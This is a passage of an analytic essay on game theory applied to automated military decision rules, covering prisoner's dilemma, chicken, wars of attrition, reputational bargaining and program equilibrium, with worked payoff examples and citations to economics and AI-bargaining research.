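| **North holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **North attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

North does better by attacking, whether South holds back (3 rather than 2) or attacks (1 rather than 0). The same is true for South, so both attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. This is the only equilibrium, so the no-automation benchmark is 1 each.

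Suppose North now installs a rule that always attacks. South would have attacked anyway, so each state still gets 1. Nothing changes if South installs the same rule. The crisis is bad for both states, but automation has not made it worse. A rule that always held back would not help North either, because South would attack and leave North with 0.

North benefited from its boats in the strait because they made South give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, no unconditional rule can change South's best reply. Automation could matter only if it made one state's action depend on the other's, as when each state's rule takes the other's rule as an input, or if both states gave their decisions to the same agent. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) studies such a shared agent and finds that in a prisoner's dilemma it can bring about an outcome that both players prefer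 to mutual attack.

The reverse is true in the graded-pressure game. The choice between human judgment and a rule with toughness 0.5 is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better with the rule whatever its rival has installed, yet two such rules leave both states worse off than if both had kept human judgment. The crisis itself is not a prisoner's dilemma when a rival eases off under pressure, because no single level of pressure is then best against everything the rival might do.

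A change in how damaging war is can also turn one kind of crisis into another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken if mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both sides. If the payoff for mutual attack in the table were −5 instead of 1, a state facing certain attack would do better to hold back and take 0. A state could then win concessions by adopting a rule that always attacked, but if both states did so, they could end up at war.

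### When the same crisis comes back

Repeated dealings can give states a reason for restraint, as they did for the firms' owners. Suppose North and South face the same crisis repeatedly, and each holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later crisis. A state that attacks first gets 3 instead of 2 in that crisis, but 1 instead of 2 in every later one.

How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a state gives to the next meeting's payoff relative to this one's. It is lower if the state is impatient or doubts that there will be another meeting. The later losses add up to

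δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ).

This is at least as large as the immediate gain of 1 when δ is ½ or more. Restraint can then last, and each state gets 2 per meeting. Restraint is not guaranteed, however, because if each state expects the other to attack every time, both will do so. The benchmark is therefore 2 for rivals with a settled habit of restraint and 1 for rivals without one.

The calculation assumes that an attack leaves the next encounter unchanged. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this condition quite restrictive. When attackers have the advantage, a state considering a surprise attack is close to playing a one-time game, because the attack changes what both sides can do afterwards. The repeated game therefore fits border raids or harassment at sea better than a first strike that could destroy the victim's forces. Oye also notes that repetition may make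 the game of chicken more dangerous, since a driver may refuse to swerve today to make the other swerve next time.

### Why a faster answer can help keep the peace

An attacker gains only until its victim responds, so a faster response makes attacking less attractive. Suppose the payoffs in the table now accrue every hour, and each hour counts for 95 percent as much as the one before. If South takes 13 hours to respond to an attack, the hours after its response carry just over half the total weight, and North does better to hold back. If South takes 14 hours, that share falls to just under half, and North does better to attack.

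Automation could then help both states. Suppose both governments need 20 hours to respond to an attack, so restraint cannot last and each state gets a payoff of 1 an hour. North then installs an automated rule to answer any attack within an hour but never attack first. South now does better by holding back, and each state gets 2 an hour. One rule is enough because it guarantees North's restraint and reduces what South could gain by attacking.

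The benefit is smaller if automation also makes attacks more profitable. If attacking a restrained rival brought 3.5 an hour instead of 3, the rival would have to respond within 9 hours rather than 13.

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how response speed affects cooperation among students in a laboratory. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. Some students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and see their partner's switches at once. Others could respond only at the end of each of eight equal intervals, and a third group made a single choice for the whole minute. Once the students had experience, the median pair cooperated 89 percent of the time with immediate responses, 25 percent with eight intervals and never with a single choice.

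In later sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of intervals from two to 60. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the enforced delay grew. With one-second intervals, it was close to its level with immediate responses.

In theory, players should not cooperate in these games because each had a known end. Both should defect in the last moment, so neither has a reason to cooperate just before it, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain why this did not happen by calculating how many points a player could lose by waiting for the other to defect. In one version, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points over the full minute, while defecting on a cooperator earned points at a rate of 18 per minute. If responses took a hundredth of the period, a player who cooperated until the other defected lost at most 0.12 points compared with the best possible timing.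 If the period was divided into eight intervals, the possible loss was 1.5 points. Students who ignored losses of about a tenth of a point could therefore keep cooperating when responses were fast.

A slower response doesn't necessarily rule out cooperation. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players who see each other's actions late can still sustain cooperation if they wait long enough before reacting.

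Fast responses can also harm people outside the game. Friedman and Oprea describe a computer system that let American airlines change their prices rapidly and monitor their rivals' prices. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

The experiment supports the argument about speed, but its conditions were easier than those of a military crisis. Each player saw the other's choices accurately, and a defection could not damage the other player's ability to respond. The students also kept control of their responses. When one defected well before the end, the pair eventually returned to mutual cooperation in 85 percent of cases.

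### What false alarms do to a fast rule

Suppose both states have automated rules that answer an attack within an hour and then never stop attacking. Each hour, there is a 1 percent chance that one of the rules mistakes a false alarm for an attack, after which each state gets 1 an hour. With later hours counting for less, as before, their average payoff is 1.84. If their governments were too slow to keep the peace, automation raises the average from 1 to 1.84. But if their governments could respond in ten hours and made no such mistakes, they already had 2, so automation leaves both worse off. If the chance of such a mistake is 10 percent each hour, the average falls to 1.34.

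A faster system may also make more mistakes because it acts on less evidence. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) note that when players monitor each other perfectly, shortening the delay in information has the same effect as lowering the interest rate, which makes the future count for more. They analyse the two changes separately when monitoring is imperfect. If a hypothetical sensor had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each reading, a system that acted on one reading a day would respond to a false alarm about one day in a hundred. A system that acted on every hourly reading would do so about one day in five.

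Jervis similarly argues that reacting quickly and severely to a rival's arms build-up does harm mainly by sacrificing the gains from cooperation and raising the risk of needless arms races and wars, rather than through the price of the weapons. A state that could survive being exploited for a while can wait for clearer evidence, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has less time, which makes a fast rule more attractive to it and a false alarm harder to rule out.

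### When a rule cannot reward restraint

Now suppose the governments are already keeping the peace in the repeated crisis, and each gets 2 per meeting. North replaces its government's judgment with a rule to always attack. South then has no reason to hold back, because North will attack whatever South does. South attacks too, and both states drop from 2 to 1.

A rule that always held back would also end the peace. South could attack at every meeting without retaliation, getting 3 each time while North got 0. The governments had kept the peace by answering restraint with restraint and attack with attack, and an unconditional rule cannot do both.

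North gains nothing by installing a rule that always attacks if South can see the rule in advance, so North would need some other reason to install it. But once both states have such rules, neither can restore peace by removing its own, because the other state would keep attacking. The situation is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves both states worse off than they were under their earlier restraint.

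Governments may find it hard to run policies that depend on a rival's behaviour, even without machines. Oye argues that answering a rival in kind requires a state to recognise what the rival has done and to control its own response. A fixed policy may also win support at home more easily than one that changes with the rival's actions. Arms suppliers and defence planners, for example, tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when cancelling it would answer a rival's move. A well-designed rule might make the response more dependable, but it would not remove the problem of recognising an attack.

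### Checking the four payoffs

Whether automation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the states' payoffs in the four outcomes of the delegation stage. Each state must do better by automating than by keeping human choice, whether or not its rival automates, and both must do worse when both automate than when neither does. The table applies this test to games from this section and earlier ones.

| Crisis and rule | Only this state automates | Neither automates | Both automate | Only the rival automates | Prisoner's dilemma? |
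|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strait**, patrol boats | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No. If the rival automates, it is better not to. |
| **Graded pressure**, rival eases off, toughness 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.5 | −0.61 | Yes |
| **Graded pressure**, rival presses back, toughness −0.5 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.61 | No. Both gain when both automate. |
| **One-off crisis**, rule always attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No. The rule changes nothing. |
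| **Repeated crisis with lasting restraint**, rule always attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No. Automating alone is a loss. |

A game that fails the test can still leave both states worse off, as the strait game does when neither state can predict what the other will install.

Leaving an outcome out of a comparison can bias the decision. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but it would avoid the much worse result of Russia building alone. The memorandum therefore favored building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, which by its own reasoning would have left Britain better off than if both did.

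Claims about AI races need the same check, as would an official's claim that military AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalises the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. Whatever its rival does, a country is more secure with more capability. But if ψ is 0.5, two countries with a capability of 10 each have a security of 5, and if both double their capability, each has a security of 10, so by this measure both gain from the race. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or if the payoffs also count the risk that the AI systems cannot be kept safe.

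Deadlock is a game in which both sides prefer mutual conflict to mutual restraint. Oye advises analysts to consider whether a conflict is a deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to cooperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that is a deadlock in each round, since two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, though, unsafe development carries a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual unsafe development is therefore worse than mutual safe development only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

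Other writers dispute whether a state gains by racing when its rival holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be so dangerous that each state would rather see both hold back than race alone. The race would then be a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium and a state races only if it expects its rival to race.

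*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a military example that passes the test. Two states choose between strict limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Each would most like to deploy alone and least like to be the only one bound by limits, and both would do better under mutual limits than mutual deployment. However, Cobben and colleagues had a language model write the scenario to fit a prisoner's dilemma. The model also matched each strategic risk in their source list to three different games on average, so the example shows only that the payoffs could take this form.

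The payoffs in that scenario come mostly from having stronger forces than the rival. Faster drones under human control could create the same dilemma. Showing that handing over the decision creates the dilemma would require comparing the four outcomes with the same weapons, varying only whether each state uses human control or an automated rule.

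## War of attrition: rules that set how long to hold out

The outcome of some crises depends on how long each state is willing to wait. Suppose the Northern and Southern fleets anchor in the strait, each waiting for the other to leave. Every day costs both governments money and risks an accident, and the first to sail home loses the strait. An automated rule for this standoff would set when a state gives up. If both states install rules that overvalue the strait, the standoff lasts longer and both end up worse off. But in the equilibrium that economists have studied most, neither state has any reason to install such a rule, so the loss needs another explanation.

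### How long two governments hold out

In a war of attrition, each side loses c per unit of time until one concedes, and the other then takes a prize worth v. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) traces this version to a 1974 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith and lists strikes, lobbying and rivalries between technological standards among its later uses.

Suppose South may concede at any moment, at a rate λ₂, so that the chance of a concession in a short time dt is λ₂dt. If North stays for that time, it pays c·dt and has a chance λ₂dt of winning v. North is equally willing to stay or leave only if the cost matches the expected gain:

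λ₂v = c, so λ₂ = c/v.

Here, v is the value of the prize to North and c is what North loses by holding out. South's rate of conceding depends on both because it has to keep North undecided between holding out and conceding. In the same way, North's rate depends on South's prize and losses.

Suppose the strait is worth v = 12 to each state, and each state loses c = 1 per day of the standoff. Without automation, each concedes at a rate of one-twelfth per day, and the standoff lasts v/(2c), or 6 days, on average. Each state therefore loses 6 on average, and their combined losses equal the value of the strait. Since each has an even chance of winning 12, its expected net gain is 0, the same as if it had left on the first morning.

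This can happen even if neither government chooses its quitting time at random. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) studies a version in which each side knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. Each side has a definite time at which it will quit, which looks random to the other. The condition for quitting is the same as when the sides do choose at random. For example, a side that values the prize at 12 and loses 1 for each day it holds out will quit once its rival's rate of quitting has fallen to one-twelfth per day.

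### Rules that overvalue the prize

The standard model can be extended to automated rules, as an illustration rather than a published result. Suppose each state installs a rule that decides when to leave as if the prize were worth k times its true value. A rule with k above 1 is tough and one with k below 1 is soft. North's rule uses k₁, South's uses k₂, and each state can see the other's. South's rate of conceding must now keep North's rule undecided, not North's government, so

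λ₂ = c/(k₁v) and λ₁ = c/(k₂v).

If both rules use the same k, the standoff lasts kv/2c. Each state pays kv/2 and has an even chance of winning v, so it expects

(1 − k)v/2.

When k is 2, the standoff lasts twice as long as it would without automation, and each state loses v/2.

If the rules differ, North wins with probability k₂/(k₁ + k₂), and its expected payoff is

v(1 − k₁)/(1 + k₁/k₂).

The table applies these formulas to a prize of 12 and a cost of 1 a day.

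| | k₁ | k₂ | Average length in days | North's chance of winning | North's payoff | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither automates** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Both install tough rules** | 2 | 2 | 12 | 50% | −6 | −6 |
| **Only North automates, tough** | 2 | 1 | 8 | 33% | −4 | 0 |
| **Only North automates, soft** | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 67% | 4 | 0 |
| **Both install soft rules** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 3 |

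Two tough rules harm both states, but neither state would choose a tough rule. North's payoff is negative whenever k₁ is above 1, whatever rule South has installed, and it rises as k₁ falls. If both states have tough rules, either could raise its payoff from −6 to 0 by returning to human judgment. Two soft rules leave both states better off than the benchmark.

This happens because North's toughness makes South concede more slowly. A rule that overvalues the strait will keep waiting even if South rarely concedes, so in equilibrium South concedes half as often. North's own rate of conceding stays the same, because it depends on how much South values the strait. North therefore concedes at twice South's rate and loses two standoffs out of three. By the same logic, North would do best with a rule that placed almost no value on the strait, since South would then concede almost at once.

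This equilibrium is hard to believe as a forecast. Myatt calls it "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling in 1989. They suggested that the weaker side should concede immediately.

The equilibrium may also be fragile. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon find that it disappears, leaving only equilibria without randomising, if the payoffs during the fight fluctuate at random and the two sides get different payoffs from leaving. Fighting can still occur in a changing environment, however. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a fight whose cost changes unpredictably, and both sides can see the changes. Each side surrenders once conditions turn bad enough for it, and both fight on while conditions are in between. An automated rule that withdrew the fleet once its daily losses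 passed a set level would behave in much the same way.

### When the side that looks tougher wins at once

The war of attrition also has equilibria in which nobody waits. If North will hold out forever, South does best to leave immediately. North then loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out. The reverse, in which South holds out and North leaves immediately, is also an equilibrium.

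If a tough rule convinced both states that the state that installed it would be the one to hold out, North would get 12 instead of 0 by installing one, and the incentive for toughness would return. But in the basic model, there is no reason why the tougher side should win.

Myatt adds a small chance of "exit failure", in which a player who wants to quit cannot and has to fight forever. Planning to hold out indefinitely then becomes risky, because the rival may be unable to quit. This leaves only one equilibrium. As the chance of exit failure shrinks towards zero, the side that people believe is weaker quits at once, even if it secretly values the prize more. Players therefore have an incentive to appear to value the prize more than they do.

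Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, gets a similar result by giving the contest a distant deadline. He finds that even small differences in perceived strength have a large effect, and that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. A state might therefore gain by showing its rival that it has a rule but keeping the details vague, though this is an inference from a model that does not include machines.

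Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero find that adding players who never quit singles out one equilibrium only if there is a limit to how much each side might value the prize. If there is no limit to how much a rival might value a sacred site or its own survival, many equilibria remain.

### A small chance of being unable to yield

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, explain early concession by what each side comes to believe about the other. Two parties bargain over a prize worth 1, and each would rather have its share sooner. Each party is obstinate with probability z, meaning that it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible party can pass as obstinate by making the same demand. If it drops the demand, it reveals that it is flexible and soon has to give in completely, so the parties end up in a war of attrition.

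The longer a party holds out, the surer its rival becomes that it is obstinate, since a flexible party would probably have given up by then. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment. If South became certain about North first, a flexible South would give up at that moment. North would foresee this and stop conceding just beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate at which it was supposed to concede. So the side that needs longer to convince its rival must concede at the very start with some probability, so that both sides reach certainty together.

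The oddity in the basic model now works in the tough side's favor. A side that would concede quickly if it could is more convincing when it stays. Abreu and Gul's steps carry over to the standoff in the strait if each state has the same small probability z of being unable to leave. If North's rule is tougher than South's, South concedes at the start with probability

1 − z^(1 − k₂/k₁).

When k₁ is 2, k₂ is 1 and z is 1 percent, the probability that the weak side concedes immediately is 90 percent. When z is 0.01 percent, it is 99 percent. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, derives the general formula for Abreu and Gul's model and notes that the weak side must concede immediately when z becomes very small.

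Demanding more has the opposite effect from caring more. Suppose two equally patient parties are each obstinate with probability 1 percent, and North demands 0.7 of the prize while South demands 0.6. South would get only 0.3 by giving in, so it loses little by waiting, and North can keep it waiting by conceding only slowly. North therefore builds its reputation slowly and has to give way at the start 68 percent of the time. A flexible South expects about 0.5 of the prize and a flexible North 0.4. A rule therefore makes the rival concede early through its stamina, not through the size of its demand.

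If the parties are evenly matched, nobody concedes at the start. When both demand 0.6, a flexible party expects 0.4, and delay wastes more than a fifth of the prize. The parties never agree only if both are obstinate, which has probability z², or one in 10,000 here, so almost all the loss comes from waiting. In *Bargaining and reputation* (2023), Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran bargaining experiments built on this model and found that people do imitate obstinate types.

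In Kambe's model, the parties choose their demands before they know whether they will be stuck with them. Kambe (1994), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment*, finds that a party has more bargaining power if it is more patient or more likely to be uncompromising. Pei (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining I*, describes the version published in 1999. If the demands are compatible, the parties reach a deal at once; otherwise, they enter a war of attrition. As both sides' chances of getting stuck shrink in proportion, every equilibrium approaches an immediate deal. The deal gives equally patient parties half each, and gives two-thirds to a party that discounts the future half as fast as its rival. Each party can secure almost that share by demanding it, because its rival would rather make a compatible demand than risk getting stuck.

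Pei asks why negotiators would not know whether they were committed when they made their demands. With automated rules, one possible answer is that a government may not learn whether its recall order works until it sends one. Kambe's result suggests that a small risk of the order failing need not cause delay if states can moderate their demands, but two fleets that each want sole control of a strait cannot.

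### Crises with resolved and flexible leaders

*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) applies the same reasoning to leaders in a crisis. Each leader is resolved with probability z, and a resolved leader never backs down. Otherwise the leader is flexible and may back down, but loses support at home by doing so. This penalty, the audience cost, grows at a rate c₁ for North and c₂ for South as the crisis continues. A state can also attack, in which case each side loses w. The prize is worth v to either side.

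North's rate of quitting at time t is

λ₁(t) = c₂/(v + c₂t),

and South's is the same with c₁ in place of c₂. The rates fall over time because a flexible leader who has waited longer has more to lose by backing down. At most one state has an advantage in equilibrium. Its flexible leader expects a gain, while the other side's expects nothing.

An earlier model by James Fearon implied that a leader whose audience costs grew faster would always be better off. Özyurt finds that this holds only if

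v/w > z/(1 − z).

Suppose the prize is worth 1, war costs 4, and audience costs grow by 2 a day for North and 1 a day for South. If each leader is resolved with probability 10 percent, South backs down at once half the time because it knows North will soon prefer attacking to retreating. If the probability is 30 percent, North instead backs down at once 35 percent of the time. The leaders' reputations for resolve now determine the outcome before either would attack. South builds its reputation faster because it has to quit at a higher rate to keep North waiting while North's audience costs rise.

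Özyurt finds that a higher initial penalty for backing down always helps a state, as when it has already paid to mobilise its troops, but a penalty that grows faster can hurt it. If this carries over to automation, a rule that imposes a large penalty for withdrawal from the first day is a more reliable threat than one whose penalty grows as the crisis goes on.

A rule without a recall switch resembles a resolved leader. If a state might have such a rule, its rival's estimate of z rises, which helps the state as long as the rival might not have one too.

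### Matched toughness and the return of chicken

Suppose again that each side in the strait has a 1 percent chance of being unable to leave, whether or not it automates. Each state now chooses between human judgment and a rule with k = 2. The payoffs, with North's first, are for a state that turns out to be able to leave. They omit the one crisis in 10,000 in which neither side can leave, which would never end in this model.

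| | South keeps human choice | South installs the tough rule |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps human choice** | 0, 0 | 0, 10.4 |
| **North installs the tough rule** | 10.4, 0 | −5.9, −5.9 |

As in the game of chicken, a tough rule now benefits a state only if its rival does not install one. If both install one, neither can expect the other to leave first, and they wait twice as long as their governments would have. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where neither state can predict the other's choice, each installs a tough rule about 64 percent of the time, so both have one in about two crises out of five.

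Yet each state still expects a payoff of 0, as it did in the benchmark, because a government that faces a tough rule can leave on the first day and lose nothing. Automation therefore doesn't leave both states worse off, since the ordinary war of attrition had already wasted the whole value of the prize and left no expected gains to lose.

The answer would change if the governments had a better way to settle such disputes, such as a custom that whichever fleet arrives first keeps the strait. If each fleet arrives first half the time, each government expects 6 and neither waits. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe a similar benefit among birds. When two color types each defend a different part of the trees instead of fighting over all of them, both do better because they lose less in combat.

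Automation can upset such a custom. Suppose people can always order a fleet home, but an automated rule might keep it there. Abreu and Gul, building on work by Roger Myerson, find that a side known to be flexible gives in immediately to a rival that may not be. A state that automates alone would then win the full 12, whichever side arrived first, but if both automate, each would still lose about 6. If neither state can predict the other's choice, each installs the rule about half the time and expects about 3 instead of 6. Both are then worse off, and one crisis in four leads to a long standoff.

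### Commitments that wear off

The rules in these examples either allow a side to yield or forbid it, but many real commitments weaken over time as public anger fades or officials change. In 2014, Ellingsen and Miettinen revised their 2008 bargaining model so that commitments decay at random, after which a negotiator can commit again. As Baliga and Sjöström describe the result, the two sides always reach an agreement, but only after a commitment has decayed. The revised model therefore predicts delay instead of the permanent conflict that the 2008 model predicted with probability q².

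A simplified calculation gives a sense of the waste. Suppose commitments wear off at a rate d, delay reduces the value of the prize at a rate r, and the side whose commitment lapses first accepts just enough to keep it from committing again. Each side then expects

d/(2d + r)

of the prize, instead of the half it would get if neither could commit. If delay costs 5 percent a day and commitments last two days on average, each expects 0.48. If they last 20 days, each expects 0.33, and a third of the prize is lost.

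Both states would be better off with short commitments, but each gains by making its own last longer. The table extends the calculation to commitments of different lengths, with North's expected share first.

| | South's lasts 2 days | South's lasts 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| **North's lasts 2 days** | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.08, 0.83 |
| **North's lasts 20 days** | 0.83, 0.08 | 0.33, 0.33 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whichever commitment South has, North does better with the longer one, because South's is then more likely to lapse first. A government that replaced a leader's promise with a rule with no expiry date would be making a more extreme version of the same choice. If both governments did so, they could expect to wait a very long time for either rule to lapse.

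## What an automated rule may depend on, and ways out of the mutual loss

Whether two automated rules leave both states worse off depends on what a rule can take into account. A government with a 20-day commitment gains nothing by shortening it if its rival's still lasts 20 days. But suppose North could install a rule that commits it for two days if South's commitment lasts two days, and for 20 days otherwise. South would then choose the short commitment, because it would expect 0.48 of the prize with that and 0.33 with a long one.

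The table lists four kinds of rule, starting with the simplest, with an invented example of each.

| Kind of rule | Example in the strait |
|---|---|
| **Fixed action** | The boats hold the channel and fire on any Southern warship that stays. |
| **Tilted objective** | A system decides how many boats to send, but values the channel at one and a half times what the government thinks it is worth. |
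| **Retaliation only** | The boats fire only on a ship that has attacked. |
| **Dependence on the rival's rule** | The boats stay in port if South's software would keep its own boats in port. |

In the game of chicken, fixed actions caused the mutual loss. But firms that could order fixed quantities could still reach the ordinary outcome. Tilted objectives hurt both states when each eased off under pressure, and helped both when each pressed back. A rule that retaliates, or that depends on the rival's rule, can also give the rival a direct reason to hold back.

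### Rules that only retaliate

Suppose both fleets have automated systems that fire only when attacked. If both systems work and use the same definition of an attack, neither will fire unless a government orders an attack, and the rules may deter that too. Such rules need not leave either state worse off, though they don't settle who gets the strait, because both fleets can sit in the channel without shooting.

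Automated rules can conflict when they count entering a state's territory as an attack. Suppose the channel is ten miles wide. North's boats fire on any Southern warship in the northern six miles, and South's fire on any Northern warship in the southern six. Each government can call its rule defensive, yet the other side's rule treats a routine patrol in the middle two miles as an attack. Each state has in effect committed itself to holding 60 percent of the channel, which is impossible for both. The rules could coexist if each state defended five miles, or four with a gap between them.

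Each state has a reason to draw its line in its own favor, since a rival that has not yet drawn one may settle for what is left. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how two such systems, like Schelling's letter-writers, might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before learning that the other has done the same.

Each side could add an exception that drops its demand if the other has already made an incompatible one, but the Center warns that this may not work. A rival that knows about the exception can exploit it by demanding more, so each side may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

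### Contracts that depend on more than one's own results

More flexible contracts can eliminate the predicted loss from delegation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game that backward induction allows. Two owners who would lose by rewarding sales might therefore cooperate through their managers instead.

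Polo and Tedeschi proved in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that with flexible enough contracts, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including wasteful ones, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure for itself.

The firms from the earlier example show why. In equilibrium, each owner in effect chooses the most profitable point on the rival manager's best-reply line. When owners can reward only profit and sales, that line has a fixed slope, so only one output is possible in equilibrium. If pay can also depend on the rival's profit, each owner can also change the slope of their own manager's line. The table applies the paper's method to that example, where each firm made 5 units and earned 25 without delegation.

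| If the rival makes one more unit, each manager makes | Output of each firm | Profit of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5 less**, as in the original model | 6 | 18 |
| **0.75 more** | 4 | 28 |
| **0.86 less** | 7 | 7 |

In the middle row, if an owner raised output from 4 to 5, the rival would raise its own to 4.75, and the first owner would earn 26.25 instead of 28. The threat of this response keeps both firms' output low. In the bottom row, the rival cuts output so much in response to any expansion that each owner is tempted to expand, and both end up earning very little.

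A comparable crisis rule would match any increase or reduction in the rival's pressure. Such a rule could leave both states better off than human choice would, even in a crisis where each would ordinarily ease off. But it would have to respond accurately to the rival's behavior, which a rule that simply favors pressure does not have to do.

Contracts of this kind can also remove the difference in outcomes between price and quantity competition. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), managers' pay depends on both firms' profits. In an example with substitute products, owners give managers who choose quantities an incentive to lower the rival's profit, and give managers who set prices some incentive to raise it. Both kinds of competition then produce the same prices, quantities and profits.

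With one set of figures in the formulas, each firm earns 0.469 under delegation, whether the firms choose quantities or prices. Without delegation, each would earn 0.48 choosing quantities and 0.444 choosing prices. Delegation hurts both owners when firms choose quantities and helps both when they choose prices, but only because their profits without it differ. If the result carried over to crises, an analyst could predict how hard two states using such rules would press without knowing whether they tend to ease off or press back, but would need to know that to say whether automation had done harm.

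### A theory that allows every outcome

If flexible contracts can support profits of 28, 18 or 7, the theory no longer predicts that delegation makes anyone worse off. A critic could fairly say that it predicts nothing, since it allows every outcome. Polo and Tedeschi say that Fershtman and Judd's model has a single outcome because it strongly restricts the contracts.

One reply is that real rules are simple. Polo and Tedeschi concede that contracts rarely depend on what both agents do, although they regard their contracts as shorthand for more realistic ones. Military designers also have reasons to keep rules simple, because they must test a rule before a crisis and a rival must understand it for it to have any effect.

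But even a simple rule can depend on what the other side does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match a competitor's price. With such promises in place, every seller can do best by charging the monopoly price, because undercutting a rival no longer wins its customers. The prediction of mutual loss is therefore most reliable where designers can make a rule tougher but cannot make it respond to a rival's restraint.

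Secret changes are another obstacle to rich contracts. If an owner can privately rewrite a manager's contract, a rival has no reason to trust the public version. Michael Katz argued that this is as damaging as keeping the original contract secret. Polo and Tedeschi found an exception when a secret side payment wastes some money and the waste grows with the payment. Even a very small waste can preserve every equilibrium. The exception may help little with software, which a government might change in secret at almost no cost.

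### Programs that read each other

A rule can depend on the rival's rule itself, not just on what the rival does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's text before choosing an action. In the one-off crisis where each state does best to attack, North and South could both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack.*

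The table compares it with two simpler programs, using the same payoffs as before and listing North's first.

| | South holds back only if identical | South always attacks | South always holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North holds back only if identical** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **North always attacks** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **North always holds back** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both submit the conditional program, the texts match and each state gets 2. If South replaces its program with anything else, North attacks and South gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even though the states meet only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. But two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's programs does not guarantee restraint.

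Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others cannot stop it from getting. In the game of chicken where a state loses 1 by yielding and 10 in a collision, each state can limit its loss to 1 by yielding. Programs could therefore support either peaceful sharing or an arrangement in which North always wins. Two similar states would still have to decide which equilibrium to play.

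The conditional program is also fragile because it compares the text of the two programs. If a Southern programmer added a blank line, or wrote the same instructions in another language, North's program would attack. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

Some programs run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a more robust example of this approach. Its program holds back outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program would do against it. Without that small probability, two copies could go on simulating each other forever. If the probability is 1 percent, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that holds back, and every copy above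 it does the same.

South would get 1.02 on average by always attacking this program and 2 by always holding back. The program can therefore discourage attack without requiring South to use identical code. But it needs an accurate copy of South's program and enough time to run it.

A program that can read its rival may also exploit it. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree, so it ends up in conflict with a program that insists on 70 percent. An agent might also refuse to look at its rival's commitments, so that the rival cannot gain by making an aggressive one. This is Schelling's advantage of being unreachable by mail, and it carries the same danger if both sides use it.

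### Making a clash less costly

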